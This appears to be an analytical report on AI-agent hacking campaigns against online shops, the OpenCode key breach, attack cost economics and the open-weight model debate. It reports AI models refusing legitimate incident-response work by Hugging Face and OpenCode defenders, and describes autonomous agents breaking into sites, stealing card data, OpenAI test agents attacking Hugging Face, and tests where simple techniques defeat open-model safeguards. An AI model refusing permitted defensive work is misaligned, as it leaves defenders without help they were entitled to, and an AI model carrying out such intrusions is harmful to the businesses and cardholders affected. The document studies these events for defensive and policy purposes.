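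The statement is harder to accept for the campaign as a whole. Fagerland saw new panels come online during his search in October, and found that many belonged to actors he had already seen. He does not say which of the new panels were AIA0001's, but that cluster had 14 of the 20 or so panels, so it probably set up at least some new ones after 25 September. A script can start a server, but somebody normally has to rent it and keep paying for both the server and the models.

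If a program produced the 1,200 tasks from a list of targets, the operator didn't need to type them out, but somebody still had to write the program and decide what counted as a suitable shop. Forlini's sentence is accurate if all of that was finished by 25 September, since it was then preparation, but not if the operator adjusted the list or the instructions as results came in. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened. Mirko Zorz reports that one task in the Unit 42 case came with details of the target's remote-access systems that a person must have gathered beforehand, so an attack that looks automatic on a panel can depend on human work done elsewhere.

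Forlini's claim also covers only the break-in. The operator earns nothing from access to a shop until somebody uses or sells it. In Gambit's case, the operator gave some of the most specific instructions at this later stage, such as where to hide code in a payment page. The September operator had probably not reached it when NorForge and Reuters published, so much of the human work may not have happened yet.

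## The attack on OpenCode and the models that refused to help defenders

Forlini's October article also covers an attack on OpenCode, an open-source harness that developers use to write and edit code with AI models. The evidence comes from the company and its customers, not from the attacker's records.

*OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenCode's chief executive claimed in July that about 13 million people used OpenCode each month. The breach involved only OpenCode Console, an optional online service for teams. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key (the code that identifies its paid account) in Console, which uses the key to send requests to the models. Team members can then use the models without seeing the key.

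### The attack by date

The fullest account is The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). On the night of 16 October, an intruder reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The next morning, OpenCode emailed affected customers that the intruder may have obtained their API keys, and told them to cancel and replace the keys.

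Later on 17 October, the company posted on X that the incident was ongoing and had affected 1.4% of Console users. The company was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fix it. On 18 October, OpenCode's co-founder, Dax Raad, wrote that the attacks had continued nonstop for 48 hours, so they had started at about the time of the intrusion.

OpenCode's 1.4% figure covers only Console users, and the company reported a possible leak of stored keys, not intruders logging in to customers' accounts. Forlini's summary makes the breach sound broader, saying that the attackers broke into user accounts and affected 1.4% of OpenCode's users. That would be about 180,000 of its 13 million users. The real number is probably much smaller, but OpenCode had not published it by 19 October.

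Anyone with a copy of a key can use the models at the owner's expense until the model maker cancels the key. Deleting it from Console doesn't prevent this. A spending limit set in Console doesn't either, because the thief's requests go straight to the model maker.

Several customers reported strange charges within days of the breach. The Hacker News lists one who said he lost $1,700 and another who reported unauthorised use of $281 on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key. Two Reddit users claimed losses of $400 and about €200. Forlini's statement that some people lost as much as $1,700 therefore depends on one person's claim. OpenCode has said only that the keys "may have been exposed", not that anyone copied or used them. The customers' reports are fairly good evidence that somebody did, although keys can also leak in other ways.

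OpenCode said the breach was related to "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training a rival model on huge numbers of another model's answers. This takes a lot of paid model use, and Anthropic said in September that the labs behind such campaigns get some of that use with stolen keys. Criminals also resell keys, so no one can tell from the charges alone why the thief wanted them. By 19 October OpenCode had not explained the link to distillation, named a suspect or described how the intruder got in.

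### Was it an agent, and was anyone supervising it?

The public evidence that an AI agent carried out the attack is Raad's word. He is well placed to judge, since his company builds software for running agents and could watch the requests arrive. But 48 hours of continuous attacks is weak evidence on its own, because an ordinary script can run for as long. It would be better evidence if the attacker changed its approach when OpenCode blocked it, and Raad may well have seen signs of this.

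It is also unclear whether the model that kept attacking was the one that had reached the old system. A person could have found that system by hand, then used a model to attack the rest of OpenCode. Someone else, such as a buyer of stolen keys, could have run up the charges. Forlini presents the intrusion, the continuing attacks and the charges as parts of one agent's attack, which is plausible but unproven.

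No public evidence shows whether a person was supervising the agent. Forlini writes that a hacker "unleashed" it, which suggests that the hacker started it and then left it alone, but OpenCode could not see what the hacker was doing. The attack is therefore not evidence for or against the "babysitter" description.

### Why a model refuses a defender

OpenCode's staff used AI models to defend against the attack. Raad says the models helped his team at first but then refused, and that OpenCode then obtained special access so it could continue. Forlini compares the problem to the one Hugging Face had in July.

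An investigator trying to find out what an intruder did gives a model the intruder's commands and malicious code and asks what they were for. An attacker may give a model the same material to improve an attack. The two requests can differ by a single sentence of explanation. An attacker can falsely claim to own the server, and the model usually cannot check. A safeguard that judges requests by their contents will therefore let some attackers through or stop some defenders, and making it stricter usually stops more of both.

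This may be why the models helped OpenCode at first. A general question about securing a server contains nothing suspicious, but a later request that includes pieces of the real attack might trigger a safeguard. Or a run of such requests may have led a model maker to flag the account.

Refusals hurt defenders most when the attacker is an agent, because agents leave so much to read. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. A person could work through it, but not quickly, and the company needed to know which passwords and keys to replace.

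### Hugging Face's solution

The company's security team first tried models from commercial services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the requests contained large amounts of real attack material, and the safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

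The team then ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the team reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the team could also analyze the log without sending the stolen passwords and keys in it outside the company.

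Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, credits GLM 5.2 with detecting the attack as well. But Hugging Face itself credits the detection to its existing monitoring system, which also uses language models, and describes GLM 5.2's role as analysis. The attackers were OpenAI's own test agents, with no criminal operator, so this was not a case of supervised hacking.

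Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the wider dispute over them. The company is more measured in its written disclosure, where it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

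SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also tells defenders to plan for refusals. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that closed models failed the writer's own team in a similar way. These individual cases don't show how often refusals happen, but they do show that the problem is not limited to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had the machines and staff to run a large model at short notice. A mid-sized shop like those in the September campaign probably has neither, so it would have to rely on a closed model or outside help.

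### Vetted access

The model makers accept that their safeguards block some legitimate work. They mainly address this by checking who the defender is, since a request's contents often don't show whether it is legitimate, and loosening the safeguards for people they approve. OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). *Cyber Verification Program*, an Anthropic help page, describes that company's equivalent.

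| Company | Level of access | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, finding weaknesses | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research and authorised security testing, with specialised models | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported weaknesses | Individuals and organisations |
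| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Authorised trial break-ins and the tools for them | Organisations only |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, after a review with the US government |

A company in the position of Hugging Face or OpenCode would need Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. OpenAI opened Daybreak Blue in August, two months before the attack on OpenCode. It gives approved defenders the same general-purpose models as other customers, but without the separate system that screens requests. Daybreak Blue fits Raad's description of special access well, but that doesn't confirm OpenCode received it.

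Removing the screening system doesn't remove the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. In OpenAI's internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with the screening on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue would therefore give an impostor who got through the vetting very little extra help in building an attack. The test did not cover requests to analyse an attack that had already happened, so it doesn't show how much Daybreak Blue would have helped Hugging Face.

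Anthropic already had a vetting programme at the time of the Hugging Face attack. In July, it blocked two kinds of request by default on its Opus and Sonnet models. One was work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. The other was work that also has defensive uses, such as exploiting a weakness, and vetting could unlock only this kind. Reading an intruder's log doesn't fit naturally into either, so the block on Hugging Face's requests may have been a false alarm rather than intended policy.

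### What had changed by December 2026

In early October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gave a target of seven business days for decisions on applications. By 2 December, the target for Defense Access was two days. That is a large improvement for a company that applies in advance, but Raad's company had already been under attack for two days when he wrote his post. A company that applies after discovering an intruder could still spend the most important part of the incident waiting for approval.

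Anthropic warns that even approved users may meet refusals and blocks on permitted work while it refines its safeguards. Both companies' programmes were running before October, but OpenCode still met refusals before it obtained its special access.

OpenAI has focused on bringing more defenders into its programme. By 3 September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), and it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. It gives priority to water utilities, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers, among others. In November it released a new specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. Users now include NATO, which has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied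 cyber defenses with AI*.

A shop without a security team can get help indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists security and consulting firms that may use the models on their customers' behalf, including for incident response. The firm keeps the access, so the shop doesn't need its own approval, but it does need to have found such a firm and be able to pay for it.

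These numbers show that many defenders have signed up, but not that models refuse fewer of them during an attack. The clearest published results concern prevention. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reported in early November that the company's work on 65 open-source projects had found 1,885 possible problems, and that maintainers had accepted 458 fixes. Fixing weaknesses in advance may well protect more companies than faster investigations would, but it doesn't help a company that already has an intruder in its systems.

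Vetted access also creates a new risk, because an attacker who copied an approved defender's key could use a model with looser safeguards until somebody noticed. Anthropic currently makes Defense Access users replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they will no longer be able to use long-lived keys, the kind that OpenCode's customers had to cancel in October. OpenAI has required hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login, for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

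## How fast, how cheap and how many

Press accounts usually give one price for each campaign, $50 a breach for the September campaign and $25 a company for the attacks on shops that Gambit documented. The $50 is the estimated cost of a break-in, but the $25 is the average cost of a scan, so the two prices don't show which operator paid less. The figures for speed and success need similar care. In the table, "calculated" marks simple arithmetic on the published numbers.

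| Measure | September campaign | Gambit's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Model costs | About $5,000 (estimate) | $7,005.71 in four weeks (account balance); $12,000–18,000 in all (estimate) |
| Cost of an attempt | About $4 per site (calculated) | $25.46 per completed scan |
| Cost of a breach | About $50 (estimate) | $53–116 for 10–15 September (calculated) |
| Time to a breach | Slightly under 23 hours on average | Usually under a day, often a few hours |
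| Work in progress at once | More than 4 attacks, perhaps 55 (calculated) | About 3 scans (calculated) |
| Breaches | About 100 companies; 1,200 sites tried | At least 27 companies; 105 projects |

### The $50 breach

Fagerland never saw a bill for the September campaign. The panels showed what the agents had done, but not how many tokens they had used. According to Radar Digital, NorForge put the average cost of a project at about $5, including projects that failed or stopped early, and the success rate at about 10%. That works out to about $50 per successful project.

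At $5 each, the roughly 1,100 projects would cost $5,500, close to the $5,000 that Reuters reported for the whole campaign. The total, the cost per project and the cost per breach therefore probably all come from one estimate. If the $5 is too low, the other two figures would be too low by the same proportion.

NorForge acknowledged considerable uncertainty, partly because it could not confirm which models the agents used, and models differ greatly in price. The estimate of $50 per breach also depends on the agents' reports of success. If one in five of the 100 reported breaches never happened, each real one cost about $63.

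The $5,000 works out to about $4 for each of the 1,200 sites the agents tried. An operator deciding whether to add another shop to the list would care most about this figure, because it is roughly what one more attempt costs.

### The $25 scan

According to the operator's own review of costs, 101 completed Strix scans cost an average of $25.46 each, with a range of $3.13 to $79.31. The headline of Sela (2026), *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers*, gives this figure as $25 "a target", and search engines show the same report under a title with $25 "a company". Both wordings could lead a reader to think that $25 bought a break-in. Constantin correctly describes it as the cost of a scan.

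At the average price, the 101 scans cost about $2,600 in total, and breaking in cost extra. That is about 14–22% of the $12,000–18,000 that Sela estimates for the whole campaign. The review may not cover every scan, but most of the money was probably spent on other things, including scans that never finished.

Sela also divides the full cost by the number of companies attacked and gets a few dollars to a few tens of dollars each. The upper part of that range is more believable, because he writes that the operator attacked hundreds of retailers, and even with 1,000 targets the average would still be $12–18.

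Sela's total is better founded than NorForge's because it starts from recorded spending. On 25 August the operator's OpenRouter account showed $7,005.71 spent over four weeks, or about $250 a day. Sela had no later spending figure, but the agents' logs showed about twice as many model calls a day over the next three weeks. If the price per call stayed the same, the total would be about $17,500, near the top of his range. For the total to be at the bottom of the range, the price per call would have to have fallen by about half, which is possible because the operator changed models.

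### A calculation of Gambit's cost per breach

Gambit gives no cost per breach, but its figures allow a rough calculation for 10–15 September, the six days in which Sela counted 27 compromised companies.

1. Subtracting the $7,000 already spent from $12,000–18,000 leaves about $5,000–11,000 for the last 21 days.
2. Even spending over those days would be about $240–520 a day.
3. Six days at that rate cost about $1,400–3,100.
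4. Dividing by 27 companies gives about $53–116 each.

The second step assumes even spending, but there is some reason to doubt that. In late August the operator ran 146 scans in about eight days. At the average price, those would have cost around $460 a day, not counting any break-ins. By 10 September much of the work had moved to Cairn running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which may have been much cheaper. But Hermes was still using Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody has published how much was spent on each.

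The calculation also leaves out any August scans that prepared for the September break-ins but includes September work on companies the agents had entered earlier. Dividing the whole campaign's cost among the 27 companies gives $440–670 each, which is too high because Sela says the campaign had affected at least tens of other companies since July. A breach in Gambit's campaign probably cost more than twice as much as a scan, and it may have cost about the same as one in the September campaign or several times more.

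### Three dollars in November

The operator in SOCRadar's November report paid much less for scans with the same tool. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) reports 28 Strix runs against 26 payment and affiliate companies in nine days. Of these, 24 runs cost a total of $75.77, or about $3.16 each, an eighth of the average in Gambit's campaign.

The 28 runs used 7.44 billion tokens, or about 266 million each on average, so the operator paid a little over one cent per million tokens. An agent sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, and model services often charge far less for text they have recently processed. This may partly explain the low price. The 24 runs also used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while Gambit's operator had scanned with GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheaper model is the most likely reason for the difference in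 cost, although the targets and the thoroughness of the scans may also have differed.

Faisal calls this "a $3-per-target break-in", which repeats the confusion over Gambit's $25. The $75.77 covers only Strix, but SOCRadar believes, with medium confidence, that Cairn carried out the large card thefts.

### Hours to a breach

Successful projects in NorForge's largest cluster took slightly under 23 hours on average, according to Radar Digital. Reuters' figure of 23 hours also came from NorForge, so both reports rely on the same measurement. It is probably more reliable than the cost figure, since the panels recorded the agents' progress.

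The average of 23 hours is compatible with Sela's finding that access usually took less than a day and in many cases only a few hours. If half the break-ins took 6 hours and half took 40, for example, the average would be 23. Gambit's operator had also scanned some sites beforehand, for a little over four hours on average, and Sela may not have counted those scans in the time to access.

Both firms measured only successful attempts, and only up to the point where the agents got in, so their measurements exclude later steps such as copying a database or hiding a skimmer.

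The agent finishes 23 hours of work within a day because it works through the night, not because it is remarkably quick. A person working eight-hour days would need about three days to work the same number of hours. A shop whose staff check their logs each morning may get only one chance to notice the agent.

### Many attacks at once

These campaigns get most of their speed from running attacks in parallel. Strix scans totaling 633 hours ran within 195 hours of clock time, an average of about three at once.

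In the September campaign, the successful attacks alone were enough to keep more than four running at once, on average. Nobody has published how long the failed attacks took. If they lasted as long as the successful ones, the 1,200 attempts took about 27,600 hours in total, within the roughly 500 hours from 25 September to mid-October. That would mean about 55 attacks running at once, or about four on each of the 14 panels. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 14 years to work 27,600 hours. The real number of simultaneous attacks could be well below 55 if many failed early, or above it if the agents kept trying until they ran out of time.

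Running attacks in parallel saves the operator time but not tokens, because fifty agents working for one hour cost about as much as one agent working for fifty hours. The operator's budget therefore limits the pace. NorForge estimates that the September operator spent about $240 and got into roughly five companies each day. Gambit's operator got into four or five a day between 10 and 15 September, for $240–520.

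### Why the success rates don't compare

A hundred breaches from 1,200 sites is a success rate of about 8%. This is close to NorForge's estimate of 10%, which counts projects rather than sites. Some attacks were still running when Reuters took its count, so the final rate may be slightly higher. Dividing Gambit's 27 companies by its 105 projects gives 26%, so Gambit's operator appears three times as successful.

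The operators chose their targets at different stages, which is one reason to distrust the comparison. The September operator checked beforehand that the shops were real and took orders but, as far as the published task shows, did not check them for weaknesses. Gambit's operator often scanned first and had Cairn attack sites where the scan had found a possible weakness. Suppose an operator scans 400 shops, attacks the 100 that look weakest and gets into 26. The success rate is 26% of the shops attacked but 6.5% of the shops scanned, so two operators with equally good agents could report very different rates.

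The deleted projects and the break-ins by Hermes alone make Gambit's 26% unreliable. The September figure divides the number of breached companies by the number of listed sites, so a company with three sites on the list and one breach counts as one success in three, even though the operator got in.

The two firms also defined success differently, which can change the count of victims. In the November case, according to ThreatRoundup's summary, the agents took card data from three payment processors and gained access to the systems of a fourth, and five more organisations had some confirmed exposure. That makes three victims if only the theft of card data counts, or nine if any confirmed exposure does.

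### When an attack pays

Chandrasekaran gave Forlini no formula for his argument that cheap, tireless agents change the economics of hacking, but it fits a simple inequality. On average, an attack pays when

*p* × *G* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* is what the attacker gains from a success, and *C* is the cost of an attempt. Dividing both sides by *p* gives *G* > *C* ÷ *p*, where *C* ÷ *p* is the average cost of a success. For the September campaign, that is about $4 divided by 8%, or $50. If we count only the cost of tokens, any shop that would bring the attacker more than $50 was worth attacking.

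Suppose a person does the same 23 hours of work on each site for $50 an hour and succeeds just as often. Each attempt costs $1,150, so a successful break-in has to bring in about $13,800 to break even. A small shop whose data would sell for $500 would bring in an average of only about $42 per attempt. The person would lose more than $1,100 per attempt, while an operator paying $4 for an agent would take in about ten times the cost. The $50 wage is invented, but even at $10 an hour the person would need shops whose data is worth about $2,800 to break even.

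The comparison overstates the agents' advantage in one respect, because few human attackers would spend 23 hours on a shop worth $500. They would use a script, which costs almost nothing per site, so small shops were already worth attacking if they had the weakness it tested for. Agents matter most for small shops whose weaknesses are unusual or take several steps to exploit. Those shops used to be fairly safe because finding a way in took more skilled work than they were worth.

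Low costs also help attackers who can't tell in advance which companies are valuable. All of the 600,000 card records in Gambit's campaign came from two companies. Most of the other breaches may have earned little, but an operator who pays tens of dollars per target can afford many poor results if a few targets are valuable.

The September operator still didn't attack every shop. The task that Fagerland published sets both a lower and an upper limit on traffic. If $50 were the true break-even point, many smaller shops would have been worth including. The lower limit suggests that the operator had another constraint, perhaps the time needed to make money from each breach, or had enough larger shops to keep the agents busy. The operator may have set the upper limit expecting bigger companies to be harder to break into, which would reduce *p*.

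### Costs outside the token bill

Published cost figures are mostly for tokens because those are the easiest cost to estimate, while the operator's time is harder. If the operator spent three minutes reading results and typing for each of the 1,951 prompts in Gambit's campaign, that would be about 98 hours, worth roughly $2,000 at $20 an hour. At ten minutes per prompt, it would be 325 hours and $6,500, which would add between a third and a half to the token bill. Neither estimate includes the work of setting up the harnesses and writing skills for them.

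Operators also need servers and connections that hide where the attacks come from. The November operator rented servers, had 3,537 proxies (computers that relay traffic to disguise its origin) and checked 188 shops' sites to find out which payment companies handled full card details. The $3 per scan doesn't include any of this.

Turning access into money costs something too. Calling that cost *S*, and the share of time and servers for each attempt *H*, the inequality becomes

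*p* × (*G* − *S*) > *C* + *H*

If, for illustration, *H* were $6 and *S* were $100, the September operator would need about $220 from each successful breach to break even, instead of $50. A modest overhead can thus quadruple the break-even point and still leave it far below the $13,800 in the human attacker example.

Some operators may use stolen API keys, like those that may have leaked from OpenCode, and leave the owners to pay for the tokens. *C* is then close to zero for the attacker, although getting the keys has its own cost.

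The gain is the least certain part of the inequality. Nobody has shown that the September operator had earned anything by mid-October. Gambit's operator had much more to sell. At $12,000–18,000 in tokens for 600,000 card records, each record cost two to three cents, so the campaign would lose money on tokens only if the cards were almost worthless. But stolen cards lose value quickly once banks learn which ones to cancel. In the November theft, about 54% of the 737,793 cards had not expired and 25% came with security codes, and SOCRadar had not seen any of them offered for sale.

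## Why experts say this is happening now, and the dispute over open-weight models

Criminals would want to use agents because they cost little, but agents also had to become good enough to be worth paying for. Jessica Ji, the CSET analyst, told Forlini that the tools have "gotten meaningfully better" over the past year or so. She said models have improved at coding, which makes them much better at analysing large amounts of code, and that they can use other software to complete a task instead of only producing text. Tests from 2026 support both explanations, though the ability to use other software probably explains more of what happened to the online shops.

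### Searching code for flaws

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested something close to the first ability in October. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users. Anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack people still using the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. The model produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a malicious page was enough to give the attacker access to files on the user's computer.

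This is strong evidence that a freely available model can analyse a very large program, but weaker evidence that it can find unknown flaws, because a published fix shows roughly where to look. The most striking figure for unknown flaws comes from a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

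The attacks on shops may not have depended much on this skill. Strix and Cairn started from a website's address, without a copy of its code, and most of the weaknesses in Gambit's cases were well-known types. Better coding still helped, since agents often have to write small programs to test ideas. But the agents got in mainly by trying many things on a live site and reacting to the results.

### Carrying out a long attack

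The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models on both short tasks and long attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, covers 70 short tasks, including finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

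GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

To test long attacks, AISI built simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. These networks are a much better test of Ji's second point, because a model has to choose its own steps, use tools and keep going after failures, as Cairn's agents did.

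GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking. So the open models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a plan.

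The simulated networks are also easier targets than a well-defended company, because no staff are trying to stop the attack and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The test starts with the attacker already inside the network, whereas the agents in the two campaigns had to get in through a public website. The lack of defenders may be fairly realistic for a mid-sized shop at night, though.

Ji also told Forlini that attackers can use "similarly-capable" open models that may be harder to set up but cost less. The open models are similarly capable only when compared with closed models that are several months old, but AISI's figures support her on cost. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs, so an operator with 1,200 targets might do better with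 the weaker model.

### The models in the two campaigns

Gambit's operator used open-weight models from Z.ai and DeepSeek for the scans and for Cairn's break-ins, and used Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 for Hermes, the coordinating harness. The September operator probably used DeepSeek models too, but may not have used Claude.

In Gambit's case, open models did most of the repetitive work, but the operator chose a seven-month-old closed model for the most central job. That doesn't fit the idea that open models are the main danger. The AISI results may explain this choice, since Opus 4.6 got further than GLM-5.2 in a long attack even though the two did equally well on short tasks. Nobody has published the operator's own reasons.

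Claude was probably useful to this operator but not essential. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had cut the operator off, they could have run Hermes on GLM-5.2, which was available from the same account, though they might have had to step in more often.

The operator paid for the open models through OpenRouter, as for Claude, and so avoided the difficult set-up that Ji mentions. Critics of open models worry most that people can run them where no company is watching, but this operator didn't do that. A company selling access to an open model can monitor its customers and ban them, though a banned customer can go to another seller or, unlike with Claude, download the model.

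Gambit's operator held 260 sessions with an agent running on a closed model. Joshua Saxe, who writes on AI and security, had argued in July in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them.

Safeguards on closed models therefore did not stop all of this use. It is unclear whether Anthropic identified or banned the operator. Anthropic was already blocking some kinds of hacking request by default in July. A week after Gambit's report, it published the analysis of a competitor's safeguards by Fasano and colleagues. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

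Those results don't contradict Gambit's, because a test covers only particular techniques and models, and a criminal may find something the testers didn't try. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, but other testers agree about the open models. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

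### The case for limits

The dispute over open weights escalated in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of their cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions against Chinese labs it suspected of copying American models.

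Forlini writes that Amodei and others have said governments may need to restrict the distribution and use of open models. Amodei takes a narrower position in the statement Anthropic published in late July. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His first concern is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, a danger he considers unrelated to whether models are open. His second is misuse for cyber or biological attacks.

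On misuse, he argues that developers can't easily put guardrails on an open model or monitor its use, and can't withdraw it once it is out. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its maker thought, the maker can add a safeguard the next day or switch the model off, but copies of an open model that people have already downloaded keep working. AISI, which also credits open models with real benefits, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

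Amodei rejects the limit on use that US officials were reportedly considering, a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, arguing that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. His argument is convincing for the cases here, since such a ban would not have affected either operator unless it also covered services like OpenRouter. He calls instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. This could still become a limit on distribution, because testing would have little effect unless a government could delay or stop the release of a model that fails.

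Critics see self-interest in this. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among those who warn of "regulatory capture", meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from rules that held back open ones. Its self-interest is a reason to check its claims against other people's tests, but it doesn't refute the argument that nobody can take back a model once it has been released.

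The strongest open models are Chinese, which is a more practical difficulty. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese government would need to agree. He thinks agreement may be possible, citing a shared interest in preventing biological weapons. A shared interest in preventing hacks of American and Japanese shops is less obvious.

Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That is long enough to find some problems, but it gives defenders little time to prepare.

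### The case for open models

The other side's fullest joint statement is an open letter of 24 July, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Hugging Face and OpenCode. OpenAI's signature shows that makers of closed models are not all on the same side. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best models.

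The signatories accept that developers can't control a model once it is released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They add that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The refusals that Hugging Face met in July and OpenCode met in October support the point about relying on closed models.

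Saxe argues more specifically that defenders gain more because there are many more of them, they have more computing power, and they control the software under attack, so they can check it for flaws before releasing it. He also thinks skilled attackers had less to gain, because they could already get into almost any organisation by ordinary means.

Amodei replies to the letter that broad access seems at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and that testing should settle the question. His example is biology, where making a vaccine takes far longer than a capable model might need to help somebody make a virus. He gives no such example for hacking, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it.

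The attacks on shops show a weakness in Saxe's argument, though. Software companies can use AI to check their code, but a shop has to install the fix, and many shops have nobody responsible for doing that. Saxe partly allows for this when he writes that what matters is who adopts the technology and how fast. His list of things to fix includes administration pages open to the internet, which is where the September agents found a way into one large company. Somebody with the time to look could fix that without a better model.

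Skilled attackers are also the wrong group to consider here, because agents add little to what they can do against a single target if they could already break in almost anywhere. But agents let the September operator attack many shops at once.

The letter opposes a ban, and Amodei says he doesn't want one either. The two sides disagree about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable if a product can be recalled, but it is much riskier with an open-weight model, because by the time the harm is clear, copies will be on thousands of machines and nobody can take them back. The signatories could fairly reply that tests before release predict harm poorly, and that wrongly predicting harm deprives defenders of a tool they could have used.

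Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked as an open model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it". He now expects an expensive change in how the industry works with software, and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

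### What a lag of six to seven months means

Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. The estimate, which Barry and Jaeho Lee published in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, comes from an index that gives each model a single score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some of them depend on only a few tests.

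| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October | 171 |

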